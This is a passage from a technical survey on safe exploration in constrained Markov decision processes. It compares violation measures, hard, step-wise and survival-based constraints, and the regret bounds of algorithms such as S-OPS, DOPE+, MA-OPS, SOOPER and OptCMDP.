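In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) therefore count only the positive terms in the regret as well, so the learner in the example loses 14.55 in every second episode. They attribute the cancellation to the learning method rather than to loose proofs. Many popular algorithms raise or lower a penalty on cost as they learn, and their policies swing between too cautious and too risky. The earlier algorithms showed this problem in simulations.

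Müller and colleagues argue correctly that a vehicle that has hit a wall gains nothing by driving too cautiously in the next episode, but positive violation doesn't count crashes either. If cost is the chance of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes over K episodes is 0.05K for both the alternating learner and the comparator, which accepts a risk of 0.05 in every episode. Positive violation reflects how unevenly the risk is spread across episodes. This matters if each episode is a different patient, because every second patient would face twice the permitted risk. It matters even more if the cost is a drug dose, for example, because a double dose on one day and none on the next may be much worse than a normal dose on both. Net violation is a reasonable measure for energy or money, where savings in one episode can offset overspending in another.

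Sublinear positive violation ensures that most episodes are nearly within the threshold, but the number that clearly exceed it can keep growing. If the total violation over K episodes is √K, it is 100 after 10,000 episodes, so up to 1,000 of them (10%) can exceed α by 0.1. After a million episodes, up to 10,000 (1%) can. Learners that start without a safe policy generally have to accept some violation of this kind.

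### A hard constraint in every episode

A hard constraint allows no violation during learning, except with a small probability δ:

P(C(π_k) ≤ α for every k from 1 to K) ≥ 1 − δ.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, emphasize that all the inequalities must hold simultaneously with high probability. It is not enough for each to hold with high probability on its own. The condition must also hold from the first episode. Many algorithms have weaker guarantees. According to the survey by Wachi and colleagues, constrained policy optimization, one of the best-known methods, has no theoretical safety guarantee during or after training.

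A hard constraint strictly limits expected cost, but catastrophes can still happen. If α is 0.001, a learner that uses its full allowance in each of 10,000 episodes should expect 10 catastrophes. The chance that it has none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The limit even permits a policy that is certain to end in catastrophe, as long as the learner runs it with probability 0.001 and otherwise follows a policy with no risk. Algorithms for hard constraints mix policies in this way. They start from a policy known to be safe and select an untested one with a probability low enough to keep the expected cost within α, even if the untested policy has its worst plausible cost.

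The obvious remedy is a smaller α. To keep the expected number of catastrophes over 10,000 episodes below 0.01, the designer needs an α of one in a million. But the known regret bounds get worse as the threshold shrinks. The bound of Zuo and Stradi is of order

√K/ρ + 1/(dρ),

up to logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. Here d is the input margin, the slack with which the policy given to the learner meets the constraint, and ρ is the Slater margin, the largest slack that any policy attains. Costs cannot be negative, so neither margin can exceed α. If α is 1/K, which limits the expected number of catastrophes to one, √K/ρ is at least K^1.5. That grows faster than KH, the most that a learner can lose. The bound is therefore uninformative for long runs when the threshold is strict enough to limit the total number of catastrophes.

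A hard constraint is suitable when the harm stays within one episode and people already accept a stated risk each time, as they do with the mortality rate of an operation.

Wachi and colleagues describe stricter conditions, which require the total cost to stay below a threshold with probability 1. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the threshold is below 1, such a condition rules out catastrophe. In the gambling example, working is then the only option allowed. Wachi and colleagues warn that these conditions usually reduce the reward. In many real problems, no policy can meet them, because Geibel and Wysotzki observe that it is generally impossible to avoid error states completely.

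### A limit on every action

A limit on the cost of an episode lets a policy concentrate its risk. With α = 0.001, the policy may take an action with a 10% chance of catastrophe, provided that the occasion arises in only 1% of episodes. A step-wise constraint prevents this by requiring

c(s, a) ≤ τ

for every action the learner takes. In the version of Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, the violation is

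the sum, over all K episodes and all H steps, of max(0, c(s, a) − τ),

so a cautious action cannot make up for a reckless one, even within the same episode.

A harmless action can still leave the learner with no acceptable choice afterwards. A driver who turns onto a steep, icy road takes little risk at the corner but may have only dangerous options further down. Zuo and colleagues therefore define safe actions backwards from the end of the episode. An action is safe at step h if its mean cost is at most τ and every state it can lead to has a safe action at step h + 1. Under the second requirement, an action is unsafe even if its probability of leading to a state with no safe action is only one in a billion.

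A step-wise limit is stricter than a limit on the episode only if its threshold is low enough for the episode's length. A learner that takes 100 actions with a risk of 0.001 each has a 9.5% chance of catastrophe in the episode. To guarantee C(π) ≤ α, the designer can set τ = α/H, which is 0.00001 for α = 0.001 and 100 steps. Over 10,000 episodes, or a million steps, that permits 10 expected catastrophes, the same number as the episode limit. Papers also differ on whether the learner may break the limit while it learns. Zuo and colleagues allow a sublinear total violation and contrast this with earlier work that allows none.

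Step-wise limits suit rules that apply to each decision, such as a speed limit or a maximum dose, no matter how careful the rest of the journey or treatment has been.

### A total risk that goes to zero

All these conditions can allow a constant risk in every episode or on every step. They are therefore no use to a learner that has a single run with no resets and must survive all T steps. Its chance of survival is the product of μ_1 to μ_T, where μ_t is its chance of avoiding catastrophe on step t.

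Suppose that a perfectly safe policy exists and that the learner adds a 0.01 risk of catastrophe on each of T = 10,000 steps. The total added risk is 100, or √T, which is a good result by the usual standard of sublinear regret. But the chance of survival is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^−44. If the total keeps growing like √T, survival becomes less likely in longer runs, even though the risk per step goes to 0.

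| Extra risk per step | Total over T steps | Survival for T = 10,000 | Survival for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | 2 × 10^−44 | 3 × 10^−435 |
| 1/T | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1/T² | 1/T | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

The probability of survival approaches 1 only if the total goes to 0, as in the last row. Such a total is called subconstant.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make the product of survival chances the learner's objective. With μ_t^m as the corresponding chance for the action the mentor would take in the same situation, regret is

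(μ_1^m · … · μ_T^m) − (μ_1 · … · μ_T).

The guarantee requires expected regret to go to 0 as T grows. The product of the μ_t gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe even if the risks on different steps are related, because each μ_t is conditional on survival up to that step. The learner never observes μ_t, since in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It has to learn from the mentor's actions instead.

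If the mentor's own chance of survival goes to 0, every learner meets this condition. The authors reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up an application if no such mentor exists.

The alternative is to add up the differences μ_t^m − μ_t. If the mentor's action is never riskier than the learner's, the difference between the products is at most this sum, so a subconstant sum ensures that the learner survives nearly as often as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove the same subconstant bound for both measures, for a learner that asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The two measures are nearly equal when the total risk is small. For example, the risks of ten actions at 0.001 each add up to 0.01, while the actual chance of catastrophe is 0.00996.

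The sum and the product give very different measures of regret when the risk is large. Against a perfectly safe mentor, a learner that takes 100 certainly fatal actions has a regret of 100 under the sum and 1 under the product. The sum is better for a fleet of cars, where each crash destroys another car and may kill more people, while the product is better for a spacecraft, which can be lost only once. Averaging the product over time would hide the risk of destruction. In the first row of the table, the geometric mean of the survival chances at T = 10,000 is 0.99, and it gets closer to 1 as T grows, although the learner is almost certain to be destroyed.

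A sublinear regret bound can be strong enough if it applies to reward and a catastrophe ends all future reward. Suppose the comparator earns 1 on every step of a run of T steps, and the learner earns nothing after a catastrophe. A catastrophe in the first half of the run loses at least T/2 in reward. If regret is at most √T, the chance of a catastrophe that early is at most 2/√T, which is 2% for 10,000 steps and 0.2% for a million. This helps explain why Plaut and colleagues, in their work on irreversible dynamics, require subconstant regret when the only aim is to avoid catastrophe but sublinear regret when the aim is total reward. The argument fails if the reward function does not record the harm, or if regret is measured from the state the learner has reached.

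### What the confidence level means

A hard constraint holds with probability 1 − δ, and papers often illustrate such results with a δ of 0.05 or 0.01. If the constraint fails, the theorem doesn't limit what the learner does. The expected number of catastrophes over K episodes can therefore be as high as αK + δK, where α is the probability of catastrophe that the constraint allows in each episode. With α = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and K = 10,000, the first term is 10 and the second is 500, so a designer who chose α carefully but left δ at its usual value would have controlled only the smaller part of the risk.

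δ is the chance that the learner will do worse than guaranteed, which someone will have to correct if the harm is repairable. When harm is irreparable, δ is part of the risk of catastrophe, so it should be no larger than the risk the designer would accept for the whole run. This part of the safety requirement is easy to meet in theory, because most bounds depend on δ only through a logarithm. For example, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises UCRL2's regret bound over a million steps by only about 28%.

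Readers also need to check what δ refers to. In the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, who train robots by repeatedly updating a policy, the failure probability applies to each update, and these probabilities add up. At 0.001 per update, the theorem guarantees nothing after 1,000 updates. An overall confidence of 95% over those updates requires a failure probability of 0.00005 per update, which increases the number of trial runs needed for each update by at most 36%. Their constraint also holds only up to an error that depends on the number of trial runs and on any bias in the estimates. They use plain δ for a different quantity, the chance of an unsafe episode that the designer permits, which is the role of α in a CMDP with catastrophe coded as a cost.

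Even a very small δ covers only bad luck in the data. The proofs assume that the model is right, for instance that the transition probabilities stay the same between episodes. If there is a 1% chance that this assumption is false, the learner's chance of failure could be far higher than a δ of one in a million.

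## Starting from a policy known to be safe

A hard constraint has to hold from the first episode, before the learner has any data. The usual solution is to give the learner one policy that meets the constraint with some slack. The learner runs this baseline policy whenever its data do not yet support a better one. Several algorithms of this kind have sublinear regret and, with high probability, keep the expected cost of every episode within the threshold.

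### Planning with costs as a linear program

Suppose for now that the learner knows all the transition probabilities, rewards and costs. In an ordinary MDP, it could find the best policy by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. This method fails in a CMDP, because whether the learner can take a costly action in one state depends on the costs its policy incurs in others. The standard alternative is to optimize over occupancy measures instead of policies, and *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) sets out this approach in full.

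The occupancy measure of a policy consists of the numbers q_h(s, a), where q_h(s, a) is the probability that the learner is in state s at step h and takes action a there. Added up over the H steps, these probabilities give the expected number of visits to each state-action pair. The expected reward of an episode is then the sum of q_h(s, a) · r(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of q_h(s, a) · c(s, a). The planning problem becomes:

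maximize the sum of q_h(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to the sum of q_h(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ α.

Some further conditions ensure that q belongs to a real policy. No entry can be negative, and at step 1 all the probability must be on the starting state. At every later step, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there:

sum over a of q_h(s, a) = sum over s′ and a′ of P(s | s′, a′) · q_{h−1}(s′, a′).

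The objective and all the conditions are linear in q, so this is a linear program with S · A · H variables, which standard software can solve. In the resulting policy, the probability of taking action a in state s at step h is q_h(s, a) divided by the sum of q_h(s, b) over all actions b.

In the gambling example with 100 steps and a threshold of 0.05, the cost is 0.1 for gambling, 1 for leaping and 0 for everything else. If G and L are the expected numbers of gambles and leaps per episode, the cost constraint is 0.1G + L ≤ 0.05. The solution has L = 0 and G = 0.5, with all the gambling on the first step. This is the coin toss between gambling and working described earlier, and the program finds it without special handling of random policies.

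Occupancy measures also make it easy to calculate the effect of mixing two policies. If the learner picks one of the two at random before the episode and follows it throughout, the mixture's occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures, weighted by the probability of picking each. Its expected cost is the same weighted average of their expected costs.

### Why the estimates need margins

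If a learner solves the linear program using its current estimates of the costs and transitions, the resulting policy will often be unsafe. Suppose an action has a cost of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. About a third of the time, the first three trials all have a cost of 0, and the program would then treat the action as having no cost. With many state-action pairs, some cost estimates will be far too low, and the program tends to select those pairs because their estimated costs are low.

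The algorithms in this section therefore put a margin of error around each estimated cost and transition probability, much as UCRL2 does. With high probability, these margins contain all the true values in every episode. Errors in the transition estimates matter as much as errors in the cost estimates, because a policy can appear low-cost simply because the learner underestimates how often it leads to high-cost states.

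The learner can use these margins to set the costs in the constraint to their lowest or highest plausible values. With the lowest values, the allowed policies include every safe policy, but also some unsafe ones. With the highest values, every allowed policy is safe, but at first there may be none. Even the baseline can violate this stricter constraint when the learner has little data about it.

For this reason, the learner has to know from the start that the baseline is safe, and it has to know the baseline's expected cost β or an upper bound on it. The input margin is then d = α − β. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that without this knowledge, no algorithm can combine sublinear regret with safety in every episode, even when there is only one state. The paper considers the assumption realistic because many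 applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. Such a policy plausibly exists for a system that recommends films, but less plausibly for an aircraft in flight. If the cost is a rare catastrophe, establishing β may take thousands of episodes.

### Safe Optimistic Policy Search

The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS), allows the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the transition probabilities and average costs stay the same. The comparator is the safe policy with the highest total reward over all K episodes. Each episode has four steps:

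1. The learner chooses a candidate policy. It shifts its previous occupancy measure towards state-action pairs that seem to pay well, then moves to the nearest occupancy measure that satisfies the constraint under the lowest plausible costs and some plausible transition model.
2. It calculates an upper bound w on the candidate's expected cost. For each state-action pair, it multiplies the highest plausible probability of a visit by the highest plausible cost. It adds up the results and caps the sum at H.
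3. If w is at most α, it selects the candidate. Otherwise it selects the baseline with probability λ = (w − α)/(w − β) and the candidate with probability 1 − λ.
4. It follows the selected policy for the whole episode and updates its estimates.

The formula for λ comes from the cost of the mixture, which is at most λβ + (1 − λ)w. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for λ gives the smallest probability of running the baseline for which the mixture is guaranteed to be safe. If there are several constraints, the learner calculates λ for each one that the candidate might violate and uses the largest value.

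Suppose that α = 1, β = 0.6 and w = 2. Then λ = 1/1.4 = 5/7, and the mixture's cost is at most 5/7 · 0.6 + 2/7 · 2 = 3/7 + 4/7 = 1, which equals the threshold. The candidate's true cost is usually lower than w. If it is 1.2, the mixture's cost is only about 0.77, so the learner is more cautious than necessary. As more data bring w down to 1.2, λ falls to 1/3, and once w reaches 1 the learner can run the candidate every time.

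The constraint applies only to the mixture, so an episode run with the candidate policy can have an expected cost as high as 2, twice the threshold.

The learner runs the candidate with probability 1 − λ = d/(w − β), which is always positive, so it can explore from the first episode. In that episode w is H, so for H = 10 and the same α and β, the probability is about 4%. With a β of 0.96, which leaves a margin of only 0.04, it is about 0.4%. The margin d thus determines how fast the learner can collect data about anything other than the baseline.

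It also determines the regret. The candidates themselves do nearly as well as the comparator, because the optimistic constraint never excludes a safe policy. Most of the remaining regret comes from running the baseline, which loses at most H per episode. Rearranging the formula for λ gives

λ · d = (1 − λ) · (w − α).

The probability of running the baseline is therefore the probability of running the candidate times the candidate's possible excess cost, divided by d. Each time the candidate runs, the learner's margins of error shrink for the state-action pairs it visits, so the excess cost, weighted by the probability of running the candidate, adds up to about √K over K episodes. The number of episodes that use the baseline is then of order √K/d.

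Stradi and colleagues proved a weaker bound, √K/min(d, d²), because they did not weight the excess by the probability of running the candidate. Zuo and Stradi added the weights and obtained √K/d for the same algorithm. For a margin of 0.01, this improves the bound by a factor of 100 without any change in what the learner does. (Stradi and colleagues also propose CV-OPS, which starts without a safe policy and accepts some violation.)

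### From OptPess-LP to DOPE+

Earlier algorithms assume that average rewards don't change, and they don't choose randomly between policies. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gave the first such algorithm with sublinear regret and no violation when the transitions are unknown. The algorithm, OptPess-LP, runs the baseline in every episode until its pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost is below the midpoint between β and α. From then on, it solves a linear program with pessimistic costs and runs the resulting policy, which is safe with high probability.

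The pessimistic costs may exclude the comparator, which could use up the entire threshold. A mixture of the comparator and the baseline is still allowed, but the weight of the baseline has to be roughly the error in the cost estimate divided by d. This can lose up to H times as much reward. OptPess-LP compensates by adding a bonus of about this size to the estimated rewards, so that the program favours policies that visit unfamiliar states. The regret is of order

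H³ · √(S³AK)/d + H⁵S³A/min(d, d²),

up to logarithmic factors.

When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, it was so pessimistic about costs that it kept choosing the baseline for long periods, and its regret grew linearly. Their own algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), also lets the linear program choose the most favourable plausible transition probabilities. It uses S²AH variables, one for each combination of state, action, next state and step. The margins on the transition probabilities are linear conditions on these variables, so the problem is still a linear program. The leading term of DOPE's regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S.

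DOPE also starts by running only the baseline, for a number of episodes of order S²AH⁴/d². This phase continues only while the baseline's safety penalties add up to more than the margin d per episode. Over n episodes of running the baseline, the penalties total at most C√n, where C depends on S, A and H. The phase must therefore end once nd exceeds C√n, or equivalently once n exceeds C²/d². Halving the margin can make this phase up to four times as long.

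Bura and colleagues tested the algorithms on small simulated problems, with 20 runs of each. In one, a wireless base station streams media to a device and can use its fast service for at most half of the steps on average. The baseline used a fifth of this allowance. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then like √K, while OptPess-LP's kept growing linearly. Neither violated the constraint. An algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that allows violations learned faster but violated the constraint substantially. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret only slightly.

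Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, reduced the bound by a further factor of √H. DOPE allows for the possibility that an error about the next state changes the remaining cost by as much as H on every step. These worst cases cannot all occur in the same episode. The variances of the remaining cost add up to at most 2H² over an episode, compared with the H³ that DOPE's reasoning would allow, so a smaller safety penalty is enough. Yu and colleagues also repaired a small error in DOPE, whose proof requires that the penalty never increases although the original formula allows it to. Their algorithm, DOPE+, has a regret of order

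H^2.5 · S√(AK)/d + H⁵S³A/d².

In a three-state problem with 200,000 episodes of 30 steps, DOPE+ had less regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint. If the baseline's margin d is a fixed fraction of H, the leading term of DOPE+'s regret bound is within a factor of √S of the best possible rate for unconstrained problems, which leaves little room for improvement.

These experiments involve only a few states, and the guarantees apply to averages over many possible episodes. Bura and colleagues warn that a system could still spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states, which in a power grid might be enough to trip the circuit breakers.

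### Learning a policy with a larger margin

The bounds so far depend on d, the margin of the supplied policy. The Slater margin ρ, the largest margin that any policy attains, may be much larger. For example, a hospital's current treatment might barely meet a limit on side effects, while an untested treatment would meet it easily. If the untested treatment were known to be safe, the learner could use it as the baseline and explore much faster.

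Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), searches for such a policy before it tries to maximize reward. In each round of the search, a linear program finds the policy with the largest slack under the lowest plausible costs and the most favourable transitions. This slack, ρ_high, is at least ρ with high probability. The learner then calculates the same policy's slack, ρ_low, under the highest plausible costs and the least favourable transitions.

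If 2d ≥ ρ_high, the search ends and the learner keeps its original baseline. If 2ρ_low ≥ ρ_high, the search ends and the new policy becomes the baseline. Either way, the baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2. If neither condition holds, the learner safely collects more data about the new policy by mixing it with the original baseline according to the S-OPS formula. After the search, the learner runs S-OPS with the chosen baseline.

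Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.95, so d is 0.05. If a candidate's cost could be as high as 2, the learner can run it in only one episode out of 21 on average. Suppose the search then finds a policy that costs at most 0.65, while no policy can have slack above 0.55. The condition 2 · 0.35 ≥ 0.55 holds, so the learner adopts this policy as its baseline. It can now run a candidate with the same upper bound of 2 in about one episode out of four.

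The search is fairly short because every unsuccessful trial is informative. As long as the search continues, the gap between ρ_high and ρ_low is more than ρ/2. Over n trials of new policies, these gaps add up to at most C√n for some C that depends on the size of the problem. So n · ρ/2 is less than C√n, which means that n is less than 4C²/ρ² and the sum of the gaps is less than 2C²/ρ. The expected number of baseline episodes before each trial is at most the gap divided by d. The whole search therefore takes a number of episodes of order 1/(dρ), and the total regret of MA-OPS is of order

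√K/ρ + 1/(dρ).

A small input margin now causes a one-off loss instead of slowing learning for the entire run. All bounds in the table omit logarithmic factors and the dependence on H, S and A.

| Algorithm | Average rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | stay the same | √K/d + 1/min(d, d²) |
| DOPE | stay the same | √K/d for large K |
| DOPE+ | stay the same | √K/d + 1/d² |
| S-OPS, original analysis | can change | √K/min(d, d²) |
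| S-OPS, improved analysis | can change | √K/d |
| MA-OPS | can change | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) |

### Why no safe algorithm can do better

Zuo and Stradi also prove that any algorithm that satisfies the constraint in every episode with high probability must have regret of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) in some CMDP. Their proof uses problems with one state, one step per episode and three actions. The cost threshold is 1/2, and the baseline action has cost 1/2 − d. As in the impossibility result for the two machines, the learner has to behave safely in two environments it cannot yet tell apart.

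The term √K/ρ comes from a case in which the action with the highest reward has an average cost of either exactly 1/2 or 1/2 + ε, where ε = 1/(8√K). A difference this small is hard to detect in K episodes. The learner must therefore act as if the cost were 1/2 + ε, and offset the excess over 1/2 by giving some probability to actions with lower cost and lower reward. The lowest average cost of any action is 1/2 − ρ, so these actions need a total probability of at least ε/(ε + ρ), or roughly ε/ρ, in every episode. Over K episodes, this loses reward of order Kε/ρ, or √K/ρ. If the cost is in fact exactly 1/2, the offset was unnecessary and the lost reward counts as regret.

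The term 1/(dρ) comes from a case with two high-reward actions. One has an average cost of 1/2 − ρ and the other 1/2 + 2ρ, but the learner doesn't know which is which. To be safe in both cases, it can give the two actions a combined probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d). With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that is 1/6. The average costs differ by 3ρ, so the learner needs about 1/ρ² trials to tell the actions apart. When d is much smaller than ρ, it gets only about d/ρ trials per episode, so it needs about 1/(dρ) episodes. In each episode it loses a constant amount of reward because it mostly has to run the baseline.

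The rewards in these examples never change, so the lower bound also applies to the easier setting of OptPess-LP and DOPE+. It settles how the best possible regret depends on K, d and ρ, up to logarithmic factors. It does not establish the best dependence on S or H, because the examples have only one state and one step. When S states can occur at every step, the leading term of the full bound for MA-OPS contains a factor of H³S, which it may be possible to reduce.

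### A floor on reward

In conservative exploration, the learner also starts from a baseline, but safety is defined relative to the baseline's reward. In the version Liu and colleagues describe for bandits, which are problems with a single state, the learner's cumulative reward must stay above a fixed percentage of what the baseline would have earned. Garcelon and colleagues extended this to MDPs in 2020.

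Suppose that the baseline in the gambling example is the policy of working, which earns 60 per episode, and that the floor is 90% of its reward. After ten episodes, the learner must have earned at least 540. Nine episodes of work earn exactly 540, so the learner may leap into ruin in the tenth and earn nothing. The requirement suits a company that wants to limit the revenue it loses by experimenting. It does not protect against a catastrophe that must never happen, because caution in earlier episodes allows the learner to take risks later.

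Zuo and Stradi mention a stricter version in their survey of related work, which applies the floor to the expected reward of each episode. This is a CMDP in which the cost of a step is 1 minus its reward. With 100 steps, the threshold is 100 − 54 = 46 and the baseline has a cost of 100 − 60 = 40, so d is 6. The policy that gambles at once earns 89.1 and has a cost of 10.9, so ρ is 46 − 10.9 = 35.1. Leaping has a cost of 100, and by the S-OPS formula the learner could select it with probability 6/60, or 10%.

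This kind of constraint helps the learner in two ways. Any baseline that earns a positive reward has a positive margin d, which is the share of its reward that the designer is willing to give up. The best policy overall also always meets the floor, so the constraint doesn't lower the comparator's reward. If the designer isn't willing to give up any reward, however, d is 0 and none of the bounds apply.

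### A threshold of zero

The same difficulty arises when the designer wants a catastrophe never to happen. The natural choice is a threshold of 0, but costs cannot be negative, so no policy has any slack, and both d and ρ are at most 0. Yu and colleagues note that their assumption of a strictly safe baseline requires a positive threshold, and Liu and colleagues allow only positive thresholds.

In the S-OPS formula, setting α = β = 0 gives λ = w/w = 1 for any positive w. The learner would then run the baseline in every episode, even though it knows a policy with no risk. It could try a candidate policy only if w were 0, which would require certainty that the candidate is harmless, and data alone cannot provide that certainty.

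More careful statistics would not solve this problem because, as with the two machines, the learner cannot tell a harmless action from a fatal one without trying it. If it must avoid any risk of catastrophe, it may never find a better action.

The theorems still hold for a very small threshold, but exploration takes much longer. Since d and ρ are both at most α, the term 1/(dρ) is at least 1/α². Allowing a risk of α in each of 1/α² episodes permits 1/α catastrophes in total. Ignoring constants, that is 100 catastrophes for a threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 for 0.001. The stricter threshold lowers the risk per episode by a factor of 10, but the learner may need 100 times as many episodes to find a better baseline.

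To rule out a catastrophe completely and still improve on the baseline, a learner needs another source of knowledge about actions it has not tried.

### Policy priors for continuous control

The linear programs above need a separate variable for every state, so they cannot handle a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, an algorithm for this case that starts from a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. This prior policy has the same role as the baseline in S-OPS, but the learner can switch to it in the middle of an episode.

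Before each action, the learner adds the cost it has incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the total is below the threshold, it takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the prior policy. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the learner has already incurred a cost of 6. It may take an action if the estimate is 3, because the total is 9, but not if the estimate is 4.5, because the total is 10.5. So whenever the learner takes its own action, the prior policy can still complete the episode with a total cost below the threshold.

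The learner improves its policy inside a learned model of the environment, where mistakes are harmless. An episode in the model ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the prior policy, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's return from that point. This encourages the learner to find behaviour that gets a higher return without triggering a switch. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration. Because the threshold is part of the simulated environment, the learner can use ordinary reinforcement learning methods instead of solving a CMDP.

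The guarantees require four main assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change gradually with the state and action, at rates with known limits.
- The dynamics belong to a class of smooth functions defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between state-action pairs, and their complexity has a known bound.
- The prior policy satisfies the constraint in every model that is plausible at the start.

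The analysis also assumes that the optimal safe policy has at least a little slack. Under these assumptions, the expected discounted cost stays within the threshold in all K episodes with probability at least 1 − δ, and regret is of order

Γ^3.5 · √K.

Γ is the maximum information gain, the most the learner could find out about the dynamics from roughly K log K observations. The regret is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than K^(1/7). Very smooth dynamics meet this condition because Γ then grows like a power of log K, but rougher dynamics may not.

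In five simulated tasks, SOOPER learned under dynamics that differed from those the prior policy had trained on. It kept the measured cost within the limit throughout learning in all five, and earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that also did so. It also stayed within the limit when balancing a pole using only three small greyscale images at a time, and in a navigation task where the prior policy was learned from 2 million recorded transitions.

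The most realistic test used a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tires to reach a goal. The learner controlled the car 60 times per second, with delays in the steering and the position measurements. In five repetitions, SOOPER learned to earn about twice the prior policy's reward while satisfying the constraint throughout.

The prior policy helped with learning as well as safety. In a simulated navigation task with a smaller target than the one the prior policy had trained on, learners that started their own policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. A learner that started from the prior policy but relied on a hand-written braking rule for safety improved, but more slowly than SOOPER.

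The experiments support the method better than the theorem. The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and nothing guarantees that the true dynamics lie within that range. The measured costs are averages over sets of trials and omit the discounting used in the theorem.

SOOPER has the same difficulty with a threshold of 0 as the algorithms for finite CMDPs. The learner may act only if the total cost is strictly below the threshold. If costs cannot be negative, this never happens, so the prior policy would act on every step. The method also needs a reset after each episode, and the paper leaves learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

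## Accepting a bounded amount of violation when no safe policy is known

Without a policy known to be safe, a learner cannot guarantee that it meets a hard constraint, even in a simple problem. Suppose each episode has one step and two actions, A and B. One action has cost 0 and the other has cost 1, the threshold is 0.3, and the learner doesn't know which action is which. If it picks A with probability x, its expected cost is x if A has cost 1 and 1 − x if B does. One of these is at least 0.5, so in one of the two cases the learner exceeds the threshold by at least 0.2 in the first episode. The general reason, according to Müller and colleagues, is that the learner cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once.

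The alternative is to let the learner violate the constraint but limit the total violation. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. It can also be reasonable on a real machine if the designer is willing to pay to repair the damage, such as a scratched bumper, or if the damage doesn't carry over to the next episode. The theorems in this section assume a reset after every episode.

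### Optimistic linear programs

Efroni and colleagues analyse several algorithms for this setting. The first, OptCMDP, solves a linear program before each episode, using the lowest plausible costs and the most favourable plausible transitions. These estimates relax the constraint, so with high probability the comparator satisfies it and the chosen policy looks at least as good as the comparator. The chosen policy's true cost can exceed the threshold by at most the error in the estimates.

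These errors shrink as data accumulate. If the error in episode k is at most 1/√k, the total over K episodes is less than 2√K, or 200 for 10,000 episodes. The argument bounds the excess in each episode separately, so it doesn't rely on some episodes offsetting others. OptCMDP's violation and regret are therefore both of order √K, even when only the positive terms are counted.

OptCMDP's guarantee requires a safe policy to exist, but that policy's expected cost need not be strictly below the threshold. The guarantee therefore covers a threshold of 0, which the algorithms that start from a known safe policy could not handle. If the cost of an episode is its probability of catastrophe and the threshold is 0, positive violation is the expected number of catastrophes, which the theorem allows to grow like √K.

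The main drawback is computation. OptCMDP's program has about S²AH variables, which is a billion for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps. A second version, OptCMDP-bonus, replaces the search over transition models with a bonus for unfamiliar actions. It needs only SAH variables, or a million, but the part of its bound that does not grow with K is much larger. Both versions must solve a new program in every episode.

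### Putting a price on cost

Primal-dual methods avoid the linear program by charging the learner a price λ for each unit of cost. For a given price, the problem is an ordinary MDP in which the learner maximizes reward minus λ times cost. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η · (C(π_k) − α)).

The Lagrange multiplier rises when the policy's cost C(π_k) is above the threshold and falls when it is below. The step size η determines how quickly the multiplier changes. In practice, the algorithm uses an estimate of C(π_k). Efroni and colleagues study two versions. The dual version finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every episode. The primal-dual version only evaluates the current policy and then shifts some probability towards the actions that score well, which takes less computation.

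The gambling example shows why the resulting policies alternate. With a threshold of 0.05, gambling at once is worth 89.1 − 0.1λ and working is worth 60, so the two are equal when the multiplier λ is 291. Suppose the dual version starts with λ = 0 and η = 100, and already knows the rewards and costs. It gambles in each of the first 59 episodes, and every gamble raises λ by 5. When λ reaches 295, it works for one episode, which lowers λ to 290. From then on it alternates between gambling and working. The comparator tosses a coin between the two policies in each episode, but the dual version never does, because one of them is strictly better whenever λ is not exactly 291.

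The Lagrange multiplier rises by η times every excess and falls by at most η times every shortfall, so the net violation can never exceed the current multiplier divided by η. In the example, net violation never exceeds 295/100 = 2.95, but positive violation grows by 0.05 every second episode. For a run of K episodes, Efroni and colleagues use a step size proportional to 1/√K and prove bounds of order √K on regret and net violation. They could not prove the same for positive violation, and they attribute this to the method itself rather than to their analysis. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise attributes the problem to oscillation, which keeps the individual policies from being even approximately safe.

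### Stopping the oscillation

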